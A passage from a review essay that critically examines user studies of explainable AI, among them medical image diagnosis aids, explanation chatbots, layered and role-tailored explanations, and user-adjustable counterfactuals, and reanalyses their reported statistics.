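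*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's account of the research, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of their first diagnosis, although the difference between the prediction alone and the language model was not significant. If any of their three diagnoses counts, clinicians did best on average with the heat map. One advantage of the language model was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

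Comparing physicians with medical students is a fairer test of expertise because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI got right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

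This measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. If two members of the public ignored the AI completely, one with 60% accuracy and the other with 80%, the weaker participant would have a 16% chance of misjudging both of the images the AI got wrong, and the stronger one a 4% chance. The weaker participant would therefore be four times as likely to count as deferential. The study found that deferential members of the public had lower accuracy before seeing the AI's answer, at 65.8% against 72.5%, but some of that difference follows from how deference was defined.

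Whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's mattered less than the researchers suggest. More participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first, so the researchers recommend that people commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. But the increase among the public, 8.4 points on average, was not significant, and final accuracy was about the same in either order.

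Other studies show that physicians can be misled. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. The physicians gave the best ratings for understandability and completeness to a written report with a box drawn around the relevant part of the image. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in the title of their paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

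Specialists may get more from explanations than primary care physicians do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists, whose balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with added explanations (p = 0.013). However, only 34 dermatologists improved with explanations, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

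In the dermatology study, the public and the physicians differed in their tasks as well as their expertise. Ford and Keane (2022) avoided this problem in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* by having the same 96 people work with both a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one. All were native English speakers living in the United States, Britain or Ireland. They judged an AI's readings of handwritten digits, some in the ordinary numerals 0 to 9 and some in the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India.

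The explanation always showed the three nearest training examples beside each digit and the AI's reading of it. Participants also saw a labelled average image of every numeral before each set. They rated 21 readings in each script, 12 correct and nine wrong, from 1 (strongly disagree that the reading is correct) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Result | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
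| Correct readings recognised as correct | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating for wrong readings | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong readings (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on wrong readings | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages seem to leave out ratings of 3, the middle of the scale. If 96 people rated 12 correct readings, each script should have 1,152 ratings, but the published counts total 1,144 for familiar numerals and 1,097 for Kannada. Participants were therefore unsure more often about Kannada, and when they did choose a side of the scale for a wrong reading, they accepted it more often than not.

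The participants did not seem to know how badly they were doing. They found the examples at least as helpful for wrong readings of Kannada numerals as for wrong readings of familiar ones, spent no longer on the Kannada ones, and reported similar trust in the system for both scripts.

Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in Kannada. Their experiment cannot establish this because everyone saw examples, and people might have caught fewer or more errors without them. In earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues, which used only familiar numerals, some participants saw no explanations. Participants who saw examples still recognised the AI's errors, but rated them as less incorrect than those who saw no explanations did. Examples can evidently make an error look more reasonable even to people who know the numerals well.

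In the dermatology study, wrong advice lowered accuracy among the public, who lack expertise, by 14.6 points with no explanation and by 17.0 points with similar images. If the same is true of numerals, most of the trouble with Kannada came from not knowing the script, and the examples made it only a little worse, if at all.

### What it takes to judge similarity

A photograph is easier to understand than a population chart like those in the diabetes dashboard, but checking a diagnosis against similar photographs requires knowing which differences matter. Ford and Keane point out that people who know the numeral 2 accept it with or without a loop at the bottom. Such people also know that a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. Someone new to Kannada script can see that two symbols differ but not whether the difference matters. Similarly, a dermatologist knows which irregularities are common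 in harmless moles, while a lay user may see only that two brown patches look alike.

This affects how useful similar images are. In an invented example, an AI is right five times out of six, and the user judges whether the retrieved images are a good match for the patient's.

| | Dermatologist | Lay user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a good match when the AI is right | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of seeing a good match when the AI is wrong | 30% | 80% |
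| Probability that the AI is right, given a good match | 94% | 85% |
| Probability that the AI is right, given a poor match | 26% | 71% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule. A poor match is a strong warning for the dermatologist. A good match should raise the lay user's confidence in the AI only from 83% to 85%, because nearly everything looks like a good match to them. The images mislead lay users who treat three convincing pictures as much stronger evidence than that.

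The numerals experiment fits this account well. The same people, given the same kind of explanation, caught far more errors when they knew how much a numeral could vary. The dermatology study is less decisive. When the AI was wrong, the public did slightly worse with similar images than without them, as the account predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also did not show that similar images help experts. Primary care physicians gained slightly less from them than from the prediction alone. But these physicians can identify only about one in nine of the conditions from a photograph, so they may not know how much each disease varies in appearance. That would make them more like the newcomers to Kannada than the dermatologist in the example. A proper test would give similar images to dermatologists, but the study of 76 dermatologists used a different kind of explanation.

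The images would also be more informative if they could count against the prediction. A system could show the nearest training images regardless of diagnosis, or put three melanomas beside three harmless moles that resemble the patient's. Ford and Keane suggest giving non-experts information about how much a class can vary. They also discuss a proposal to show experts typical examples and near misses, but note that it was not based on user tests.

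Even well-chosen examples cannot show how many images of a disease the data contains. The researchers' collection of 108,585 images included only 248 of Lyme disease, but a physician shown three pictures of a Lyme rash could not tell whether there were 248 or 20,000. A count beside the pictures would reveal the shortage. A heat map on each retrieved image could also show whether the model had matched the rash or something in the background.

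## Showing explanations in sequence, together or in conversation

Adding counts or heat maps to the retrieved skin images would also give readers more to look at, so designers would have to decide what appears first, what stays hidden until someone clicks, and whether people can ask questions. These choices may affect how well an explanation works even when its content stays the same.

### One at a time or all at once

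In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in DashAI, an open-source program for training models without writing code. Ten machine-learning novices and ten experts trained models to predict which customers would leave a company, then examined one of the models with three model-centric explanations. Half of each group produced and interpreted the explanations one at a time, and the other half produced all three before interpreting them together.

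One of the three was a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with a single feature. For a value *v* of feature *j*, the program gives that value to all *n* records, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

Repeating this for many values of *v* produces a curve. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's performance falls. If shuffling glucose cuts a diabetes model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, glucose has an importance of 8 percentage points. Both explanations are global, while the third, Kernel SHAP, is local.

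| Task | Who did it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open the explanation screen | Everyone | 100% |
| Permutation feature importance | One-at-a-time group | 100% |
| Partial dependence plot | One-at-a-time group | 90% |
| Kernel SHAP | One-at-a-time group | 80% |
| All three explanations | Together group | 90% |

The paper reports 20 participants for every task, but its appendix assigns each of the last four tasks to only one group. The 80% success rate for Kernel SHAP therefore probably means eight people out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. To succeed, participants had to display the explanation and interpret it aloud. The listed criterion does not require the interpretation to be correct, so the success rates are better evidence of usability than of understanding.

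Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing the explanations (p = 0.38), but with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a large difference. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who were more critical of the level of detail and completeness, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.082).

Designers would benefit most from knowing whether novices do better with one arrangement and experts with another. But the study had only five people for each combination of expertise and arrangement, and even a simple comparison between two groups of five could reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. Abarca and colleagues write that explanations improved participants' confidence and sense that the model was predictable, but they had no group without explanations and no ratings from beforehand,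 so they could not measure an improvement.

The study also lacked a data-centric explanation, which would have been easy to include. Its models used the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a customer by finding the most similar customers in the training data. DashAI could have shown those customers next to the SHAP chart.

Other studies suggest that people shown several explanations together may not use them all. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), participants found that having both local and global explanations gave them a better understanding of how the system could improve than either kind alone. Yet nine of 30 said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted an image classifier's output. They were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with global explanations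 and 82% with both global and local ones. No group had local explanations alone, so the local ones may have produced the whole gain.

Springer and Whittaker (2018) found in *Progressive Disclosure* that constant feedback distracted people and disrupted the rough rules they had formed about how a system worked. They suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors. That may be acceptable in a low-stakes application, but in a clinic, someone who never opens the next screen might not learn that half the insulin values are missing.

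### Charts with a chatbot beside them

A chatbot can also limit what is on the screen by showing explanations only when users ask for them. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that was at first mainly a chat, with charts shown on request. Two nurses who reviewed it wanted explanations of individual patients instead of the whole model, and advice on reducing a patient's risk. The researchers rebuilt it as a dashboard with permanent chart panels and a chatbot at the side.

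The panels show the patient's measurements, the importance of each feature, recommendations and "AI-observed ranges". If the model predicts diabetes for a patient, the system takes everyone in the Pima data with the same prediction and finds the middle half of their values for each important feature. It shows this range beside one from the medical literature. The ranges combine data with model behaviour, but they only describe the people who received a prediction and don't show which values led the model to make it.

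Seventeen of the study's 30 healthcare professionals said that overlap between the two ranges increased their trust. But the researchers had tried a wider range and chose the middle half partly because it matched the medical ranges well, so some of the overlap that reassured participants resulted from this choice.

Of the 30 participants, 23 were nurses. Twenty-nine said the chatbot helped them explore and understand the explanations, and 20 said its text clarified the charts. Average understandability rose from 3.77 (apparently out of 5) for the opening task to 4.05 for the chatbot task, and trust rose from 3.37 to 3.88. These increases are hard to interpret because the chatbot task always came last, its questionnaire came from a different source, and no group had only the charts. The researchers also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the others, which removed those most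 likely to find a chatbot unnecessary.

Scientific references increased trust for 28 participants according to the paper's findings, or 29 according to its discussion. But eight participants were still suspicious because they did not know where the AI's data came from. One said, "I don't know enough about the datasets the AI is using". A short data-centric explanation would have been more relevant to that concern than references about diabetes, which don't describe the patients in the training data.

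### From a question to an explanation method

A chatbot that explains AI decisions has to turn a question in everyday language into a calculation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matched questions about loan decisions to five explanation methods.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which features influenced this prediction most? | SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | Counterfactual |
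| What would the model predict for different values? | What-if tool |
| How does this feature affect predictions in general? | Partial dependence plot |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | Path through a decision tree |

All five methods are model-centric, so a user who asked how many young applicants were in the training data would get no useful answer. A chatbot can explain only what its methods cover, even if it interprets the question correctly.

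Samimi and colleagues' system compares each question with a list of questions it supports. If one is similar enough, a small language model translates the user's question into a command for the matching analysis. Otherwise, the system sends the question to Claude Haiku, a general language model, along with the patient's values, recent conversation and the contents of the current chart.

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) used a single general language model to choose which functions to run in response to a user's question. If a doctor asks for the prediction for patient 42 and the features that mattered most to it, the language model receives the question, part of the earlier conversation and a list of 20 functions, some of which describe the dataset. It replies with two function calls for patient 42, one for the prediction and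 one for the SHAP values, and a sentence describing what it will do. The system's server runs the functions and puts the results into fixed templates without sending the results to the language model.

This method of routing works well for simple requests. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version for energy forecasts that interpreted up to 94% of test questions correctly. The published figure for an older system was 76.8%, but on different questions. Barbu and colleagues then built a harder test of 343 requests about heart disease. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they used in their user study, made the right calls, or correctly made none, in 87% of cases. It was right for 94% of direct questions, but for only two of the 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation.

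When the user had not specified a patient, some of the other language models used patient 0 or 1 without indicating this. A nurse could then receive a correctly calculated explanation of the wrong patient's risk.

### Statements that the explanation does not support

Fixed templates prevent a language model from misreporting SHAP values, but they can read stiffly, so many systems have the model write the explanation from the values instead. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education. The models sometimes made plausible but false statements, which certain feature values tended to trigger. Those values were more common in some social groups, so the accuracy of the explanations differed between groups. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

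*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automatically checks written explanations of SHAP values. One component extracts each feature's rank, the direction of its effect and its value from the text, then compares them with the original SHAP table. Another turns any mismatch into instructions for correcting the text.

A check like this can miss unsupported claims. Suppose the table shows that glucose added nine percentage points to a patient's risk, and the text reads, "Your glucose added nine points because you have been eating more sugar." The rank, direction and value are correct, but the table contains nothing about diet, and neither SHAP nor the diabetes model supplied that cause. Requests for advice create a similar problem. In Barbu and colleagues' test, the system had no function for recommending treatment, but some language models responded to questions about treatment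 by running a series of explanations of the patient's prediction.

A safer design would visibly separate calculated results, medical references and the chatbot's own comments. One of Barbu and colleagues' participants named Gemini when asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who confuses the chatbot with the decision tree might trust a prediction because the chatbot writes well.

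### Chat against a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds to use both the assistant and a dashboard, in varying order. They excluded five for signs of dishonest AI use or of taking part improperly for the payment. The five they analysed were mostly students.

Four of the five participants gave the correct local answer when they used the assistant to find the most important feature for one patient. When they used the dashboard for another patient, all five named the feature that was most important globally. The dashboard put global and local charts side by side, and two participants wrote that they were unsure which one to use. The assistant avoided this confusion by showing the result for the patient in the question.

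Another comparison is less fair because participants had to describe the model when using the assistant but the dataset when using the dashboard. The better answers with the assistant may therefore have come from an easier question. Participants generally found the assistant easier to use, but median trust was the same for both. All three people interviewed afterwards wanted a tool that combined the two. The three energy specialists in the earlier study all gave the assistant top marks for ease of use and future use, but they had tried the dashboard first, so they had already practised the task.

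He and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 306 people, who judged ten loan applications before and after seeing advice from an AI that was 70% accurate. Different groups had no explanations, a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons or a chat with a language model. (Another group had a scripted chat that referred to the features behind their first decision, with similar results to the ordinary scripted one.)

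| | No explanations | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, and they did so significantly more often with the language model than with the dashboard. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the hypothesis tests showed no significant advantage in either understanding or trust.

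The language-model group also scored lowest on He and colleagues' objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features each participant considered most important with the SHAP ranking. The low score may not reflect poor understanding, because participants listed the features behind their own decision. Someone who understood the AI's reasoning and rejected it could have scored badly.

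### Layers for healthcare reviews

*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026) proposes a layered display for a system that would sort patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals into positive and negative. A plain sentence would give the reason for each classification. Users could then open the phrases that influenced it and, below those, a ranking of features.

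The researchers surveyed 60 people about the idea before building this display. Most (82%) agreed that the system would save time, and the same share expected explanations to increase their trust. Text combined with visuals or keywords was the most popular format (45%), followed by text alone (27%), highlighted keywords (20%) and graphs alone (8%). These answers are expectations, and they come from an unusual group, in which 95% had a degree and 70% reported at least intermediate knowledge of AI.

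Alamoudi and Solaiman also say the survey showed a clear preference for starting with a concise summary, but they report no survey results comparing a layered display with any other kind. Participants wanted simplicity, and five complained that they might get too much information, but a single short explanation would also address both concerns. The direct suggestion to layer explanations came from one of five AI specialists interviewed separately.

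The planned experiment will compare a short text with the same kind of text plus highlighted phrases. This tests the highlighting, but it will not settle the question of layers either. To test layers, the researchers would have to give another group all the same information at once.

Evidence from other settings on how much detail users want is mixed. Interviewees in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) described being overwhelmed by explanations, and one said users often read only the first sentence of a long text. But in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), six of eight people who used AI to analyse sleep recordings wanted a medium amount of detail, two wanted a lot and nobody chose "brief". A first screen should therefore probably contain a reason as well as a result.

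### Three people ask why a risk score rose

The following design is illustrative, and nobody has tested it. A clinic's screen shows that a patient's predicted risk of diabetes rose from 45% to 60% between two visits. Her glucose rose from 110 to 122 and her BMI from 30 to 31. Between the visits, the clinic also replaced false zeros in its glucose records and retrained its linear model. Running the old and new models on both sets of measurements gives four scores.

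| | Measurements at first visit | Measurements at second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 60% |

Calculated with the old model, the patient's measurements account for seven points of the 15-point rise and the retraining for eight. With the new model, the split is ten and five. The splits differ because glucose has a weight of 0.0075 in the new model instead of 0.005, so the same increase in glucose adds nine points instead of six. BMI adds one point in both models.

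A SHAP chart of the latest prediction compares the patient with the average patient, not with her own earlier results, so it would not explain this rise. *DynSurvX* (2026) extends SHAP to repeated measurements for models that predict when an event will happen. Here, the explanation also has to cover the change in the training data.

| Reader | First screen | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her risk is 60%. The same calculation gives 50% for her last visit, and higher glucose explains most of the rise. The clinic has changed the calculation since she saw 45%. | Her risk beside the average, in numbers and words; suggested questions for the nurse; what the score can't tell her |
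| Nurse | Scores of 50% and 60% from the new model; nine points from glucose and one from BMI; a notice about the retraining | Glucose over time with the recommended range; the patient's place among the clinic's patients; missing measurements |
| Data scientist | All four scores, both model versions and the correction to the data | Old and new weights; glucose distributions before and after the correction; accuracy for different groups of test patients |

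All three first screens are small hybrid explanations, because they mention both the patient's effect on the score and the change to the model or its data. They differ mainly in how much detail they give. The notice about retraining stays on the first screen for everyone, since without it a patient who compares 45% with 60% may think her health has worsened more than it has.

Existing systems contain some of these parts. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) shows a person's diabetes risk with the population average and a description in words. *Show Me How* (2025) offers suggested questions to people who ask a chatbot about their heart risk, and *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) puts prepared questions in a panel of a clinical dashboard. Prepared questions also make routing easier,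 because developers can check each answer in advance.

The nurse's second layer resembles AICare, a system for kidney and pregnancy care that Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. It plots risk over time and lets clinicians open the history behind each important factor. Sixteen clinicians reported less workload and more confidence with it, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively, often to challenge the AI, while junior ones used the display to organise their analysis. Two nurses might therefore want different amounts of the second layer, and the system could not work out how much each wants from job title alone.

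If the nurse typed her question into a chatbot, the answer would depend on which functions the chatbot could use. A chatbot that could only retrieve the latest prediction and its SHAP values might explain why the score is high instead of why it rose. In Barbu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite correctly handled only 64% of the requests that no function supported. The clinic would need to add a function that runs both models on both visits, or have the chatbot say that it can't explain the change.

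## Explanations tailored to a profile or adjusted by the user

The clinic's three screens use role-based tailoring, in which a designer decides in advance what patients, nurses and data scientists see. A system can also keep a profile of each reader, including their expertise and past reactions, and have a language model write an explanation to suit that reader. Or it can let people adjust the explanation themselves through settings. The main studies of these approaches used different tasks and participants, and none compared data-centric, model-centric and hybrid explanations.

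### Roles for security analysts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, and decided whether each was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm. The AI's recommendation came with a bar showing its confidence, a written rationale of two or three sentences, a counterfactual, or a confidence bar with a rationale that opened on request. (Rajhans calls this last style "hybrid", which adds yet another meaning to the word.)

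| | Confidence bar | Rationale | Counterfactual | Bar and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

According to Rajhans, novices over-trusted the fluent rationales, which people read quickly and sometimes accepted uncritically. Professionals preferred structured explanations or ones they could edit, and several hesitated to trust loose prose. These findings are plausible but hard to check, because the published figures combine the two groups. Rajhans also calls the trust rating "trust calibration", although it measures only how much people trusted the AI. Showing over-trust requires knowing how often novices accepted wrong recommendations, but the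 paper does not report how often the AI was wrong.

The result for accuracy also looks too strong. With four alerts per style, each person could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If every decision had a 74% chance of being correct, the average in the table, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 22 points by chance alone. The published test statistic implies about 9. With the larger figure, the p-value would be around 0.05 instead of below 0.001. Nearly everyone may have judged the same alerts correctly, which would reduce the spread, but otherwise the differences between styles are much less certain than they appear.

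Rajhans then recommends explanations for three roles. Junior analysts would start with a rationale and could open a counterfactual. Senior analysts would start with confidence and a counterfactual, and could open the raw feature contributions. Incident commanders and executives would get a summary, with a detailed audit trail behind it.

The experiment did not test this scheme. It had no group of commanders or executives, and summaries, raw feature contributions and audit trails were not among the four styles. The scheme also starts juniors with the explanation that novices over-trusted. A confidence bar with an optional rationale might be a safer start, since participants were most accurate with it overall. Every participant used all four styles, so Rajhans could check part of this by publishing the students' and analysts' accuracy separately.

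### A profile that guides a language model

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people on a building site or a farm. A planning algorithm produces the plans, so the explanations contain nothing about training data. COMPASS sorts users into AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. It chooses the level of detail (high or summary), the tone (formal or casual) and the format (paragraph, step-by-step list or bullet points), then instructs a language model to explain the plan in that style to someone with that profile.

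COMPASS bases its choices on past reactions. If people with a given profile have accepted an option *a* times and rejected it *b* times, it estimates the probability of acceptance as

$$r = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}$$

and gives the option a score of

$$u = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}$$

The added 1 and 2 mean that an untried option starts with a probability of one half. κ is 1 if the option suits the user's current attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. COMPASS cannot observe attention or understanding directly, so it weights the scores by how likely each level is. The exponent makes an improvement count slightly more for an option that people often reject. It comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses.

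In the researchers' demonstration, AI experts had accepted paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, giving a probability of acceptance of 0.77 and, for a well-matched user, a score of 16.9. After more feedback, the counts were 34 and 57, so the probability fell to 0.38 and the score to 11.3, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. At the end of a long working day, it predicted that the same user's attention had dropped and produced a short bulleted version. This step assumes software that can predict attention, which the researchers did not build.

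The feedback comes from everyone with the same profile, so an expert who likes paragraphs will get a list if other experts have rejected paragraphs. COMPASS also aims for explanations that users accept, but people can easily accept an explanation they have misunderstood.

Vázquez and colleagues asked 32 people to rate an explanation written for their profile, choose the detail, tone and format they would prefer, and rate a new version. For the building site, 40 of the 96 ratings rose, 26 stayed the same and 30 fell, even though participants had chosen the new settings themselves. The four domain experts lowered seven of their ratings and raised three, but they had started with scores of 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

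### Recognising an audience and helping it

Five academics with a background in computer science then guessed the intended readers of 72 explanations. The table shows how often they were right.

| Intended reader | Building site | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Domain expert | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-expert | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Published overall figure | 49.8% | 62.4% |

The evaluators recognised 14 out of 60 (23.3%) of the farm explanations for non-experts, fewer than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three profiles. The overall figures are higher than the averages of the three rows (about 45% and 57%), perhaps because they leave out the 11% or 12% of answers that were "unsure".

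The 90% for AI experts is less impressive given the 23.3% for non-experts. Someone who thought every farm explanation was for an AI expert would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the other two. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" made explanations seem meant for AI experts, which would raise the first figure and lower the second.

The test was also harder than necessary. The 72 explanations covered every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so half of those for non-experts were generated with an instruction to be technical and formal. The results might have been better if the test had included only the versions that COMPASS would choose for each profile.

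Even perfect recognition would not show that the explanations helped anyone. Evaluators can recognise a text for non-experts by features such as short sentences and an everyday analogy. But what a non-expert learns from it, if anything, depends on what they already know, and no non-experts took part in this test.

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether explanations matched an intended level of education and whether readers found them informative. The explanations answered general questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Evaluators matched GPT-4's answers to the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 79% for answers the researchers had collected from websites. The next study used only the GPT-4 answers that evaluators had matched correctly. Adults with different levels of education judged whether an answer taught them a new concept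 and connected it to something they knew. Among people with a graduate degree in physics, the answers intended for graduates did both for only 19% of questions.

On average, participants found the collected answers about 20% more informative than GPT-4's. GPT-4 is an old model, and participants judged their own learning, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. Still, the results show that an explanation can seem suited to its audience without being very informative to them.

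### Fixed, random and self-chosen settings

Letting people adjust an explanation avoids guessing at their profile but gives them more to do. Interactive explanations often contain more information than static ones, which makes it hard to tell whether control itself helps. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate the effect of control from that of extra information in a laboratory experiment with 64 people. They used artificial data with five inputs, labelled A to E, three of which affected the outcome. Participants had 30 minutes to work out which inputs mattered. They did this by choosing from ten records and requesting counterfactuals, ten at a time.

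The settings changed how the algorithm measured the size of a change to a record:

$$d = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Here *x* is the original record, *x*′ is the counterfactual and *w* is the weight on each input. The algorithm searches for counterfactuals with a small *d*. Suppose it can alter the outcome by changing A by 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, or B by 4 on a scale of 0 to 20. With equal weights, *d* is 0.3 for changing A and 0.2 for changing B, so the algorithm changes B. If the weight on B doubles, *d* for changing B rises to 0.4 and the algorithm changes A instead. The settings could also keep an input fixed.

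One group had fixed, equal weights. A second had weights and exclusions that the system set at random each time, and a third chose its own. All three could request as many counterfactuals as they liked.

| Average | Fixed | Random | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records selected plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Share of inputs excluded | Not available | 14% | 33% |
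| Objective understanding (0–10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People who controlled the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings. They also excluded more inputs than the random settings did, which the researchers interpret as keeping the task manageable. Compared with fixed settings, control made the task more demanding and frustrating, and objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Each group had only 21 or 22 people, so control could have lowered objective understanding by up to about 1.2 points or raised it by up to about 0.6 relative to fixed settings.

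People with fixed settings reported significantly better understanding than people who chose their own. Kölmel and colleagues link this to the illusion of explanatory depth, but the fixed group did at least as well on the objective questions, so its higher ratings were not clearly an illusion. The people with sliders may have underrated themselves, because they were rating the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works" and their application included controls that the fixed group didn't have to understand.

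The controls may also have been confusing. In one place, the paper describes a higher slider value as making an input less likely to change. In another, it gives the highest value a weight close to zero, which would make the input more likely to change. If participants received the wrong description, some of their frustration came from poor instructions rather than from having control.

The researchers call the participants non-experts, but they were students of technical subjects, and about half were studying computer science. Most knew little or nothing about XAI, though 45 of the 64 reported some or profound knowledge of AI. The results exclude six others who failed questions about the tutorial. Lay users might well find the sliders harder.

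Manual control did lead to more accurate models in Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert's experiment, but the healthcare workers in that experiment were changing the model's training data. Participants in Kölmel and colleagues' study could change only the explanation, and the letters A to E did not let them use any previous knowledge.

People don't always prefer the explanation that works best for them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), participants directed a simulated car with help from an assistant that gave wrong directions about 30% of the time. They made more mistakes when the system chose explanations by preference alone than when it also considered how well each person did with each type. The task was rather artificial, since participants had learned to spot planted clues to wrong advice,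 such as a mention of the weather. Still, a system that simply remembers a user's favourite settings could make that user worse at catching errors.

### Adjusting health advice by talking to a chatbot

Users may find it easier to adjust an explanation through conversation than with sliders. *Show Me How*, by Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, describes a chatbot that helps people reduce a predicted risk of heart disease. When someone asks for advice, the chatbot runs the prediction model and a counterfactual algorithm that alters only things a patient can change. A language model then checks whether the advice is practical for this patient. If the user replies that a suggestion won't work, the chatbot looks for another. Users can thus state personal limits like those in Budde and colleagues' work without setting them all in advance.

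The screen also showed the patient's measurements on charts of the data, with warnings beside values far from the recommended range. The system was therefore a hybrid, but everyone saw both parts. No group saw ordinary counterfactuals either, so the study can't show what the chatbot added.

The 34 participants had no technical knowledge of AI but knew about heart disease from a patient's point of view. Twenty had used chatbots before, and the researchers called them "informed" users. The other 14 were "novices" with little or no such experience. Between 82% and 94% of participants completed each of three tasks: finding the main reason for a risk score, finding ways to reduce the score, and testing the effect of a change. The informed users scored about 19% higher than the novices (p = 0.006). They asked more follow-up questions, while novices often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with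 it.

About 65% of informed users (13 of 20) and 29% of novices (4 of 14) used the charts to check the advice. The paper does not report a p-value for this difference, but an exact test on these counts gives about 0.08. The researchers see a possible tendency towards over-reliance among novices, though they did not measure it directly. They also found no false or harmful answers in the conversations, so a novice who accepted the advice without checking was not making an obvious mistake. A better test would include some bad advice and count how many people in each group followed it.

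The study is a reason to doubt that user control will most help the people who need it most. Participants who already knew how to question a chatbot benefited more from using one. Suggested questions did not remove this difference, because only four of the 34 participants used them, even though people in an earlier trial had asked for the feature.

### Wrong profiles and changing expertise

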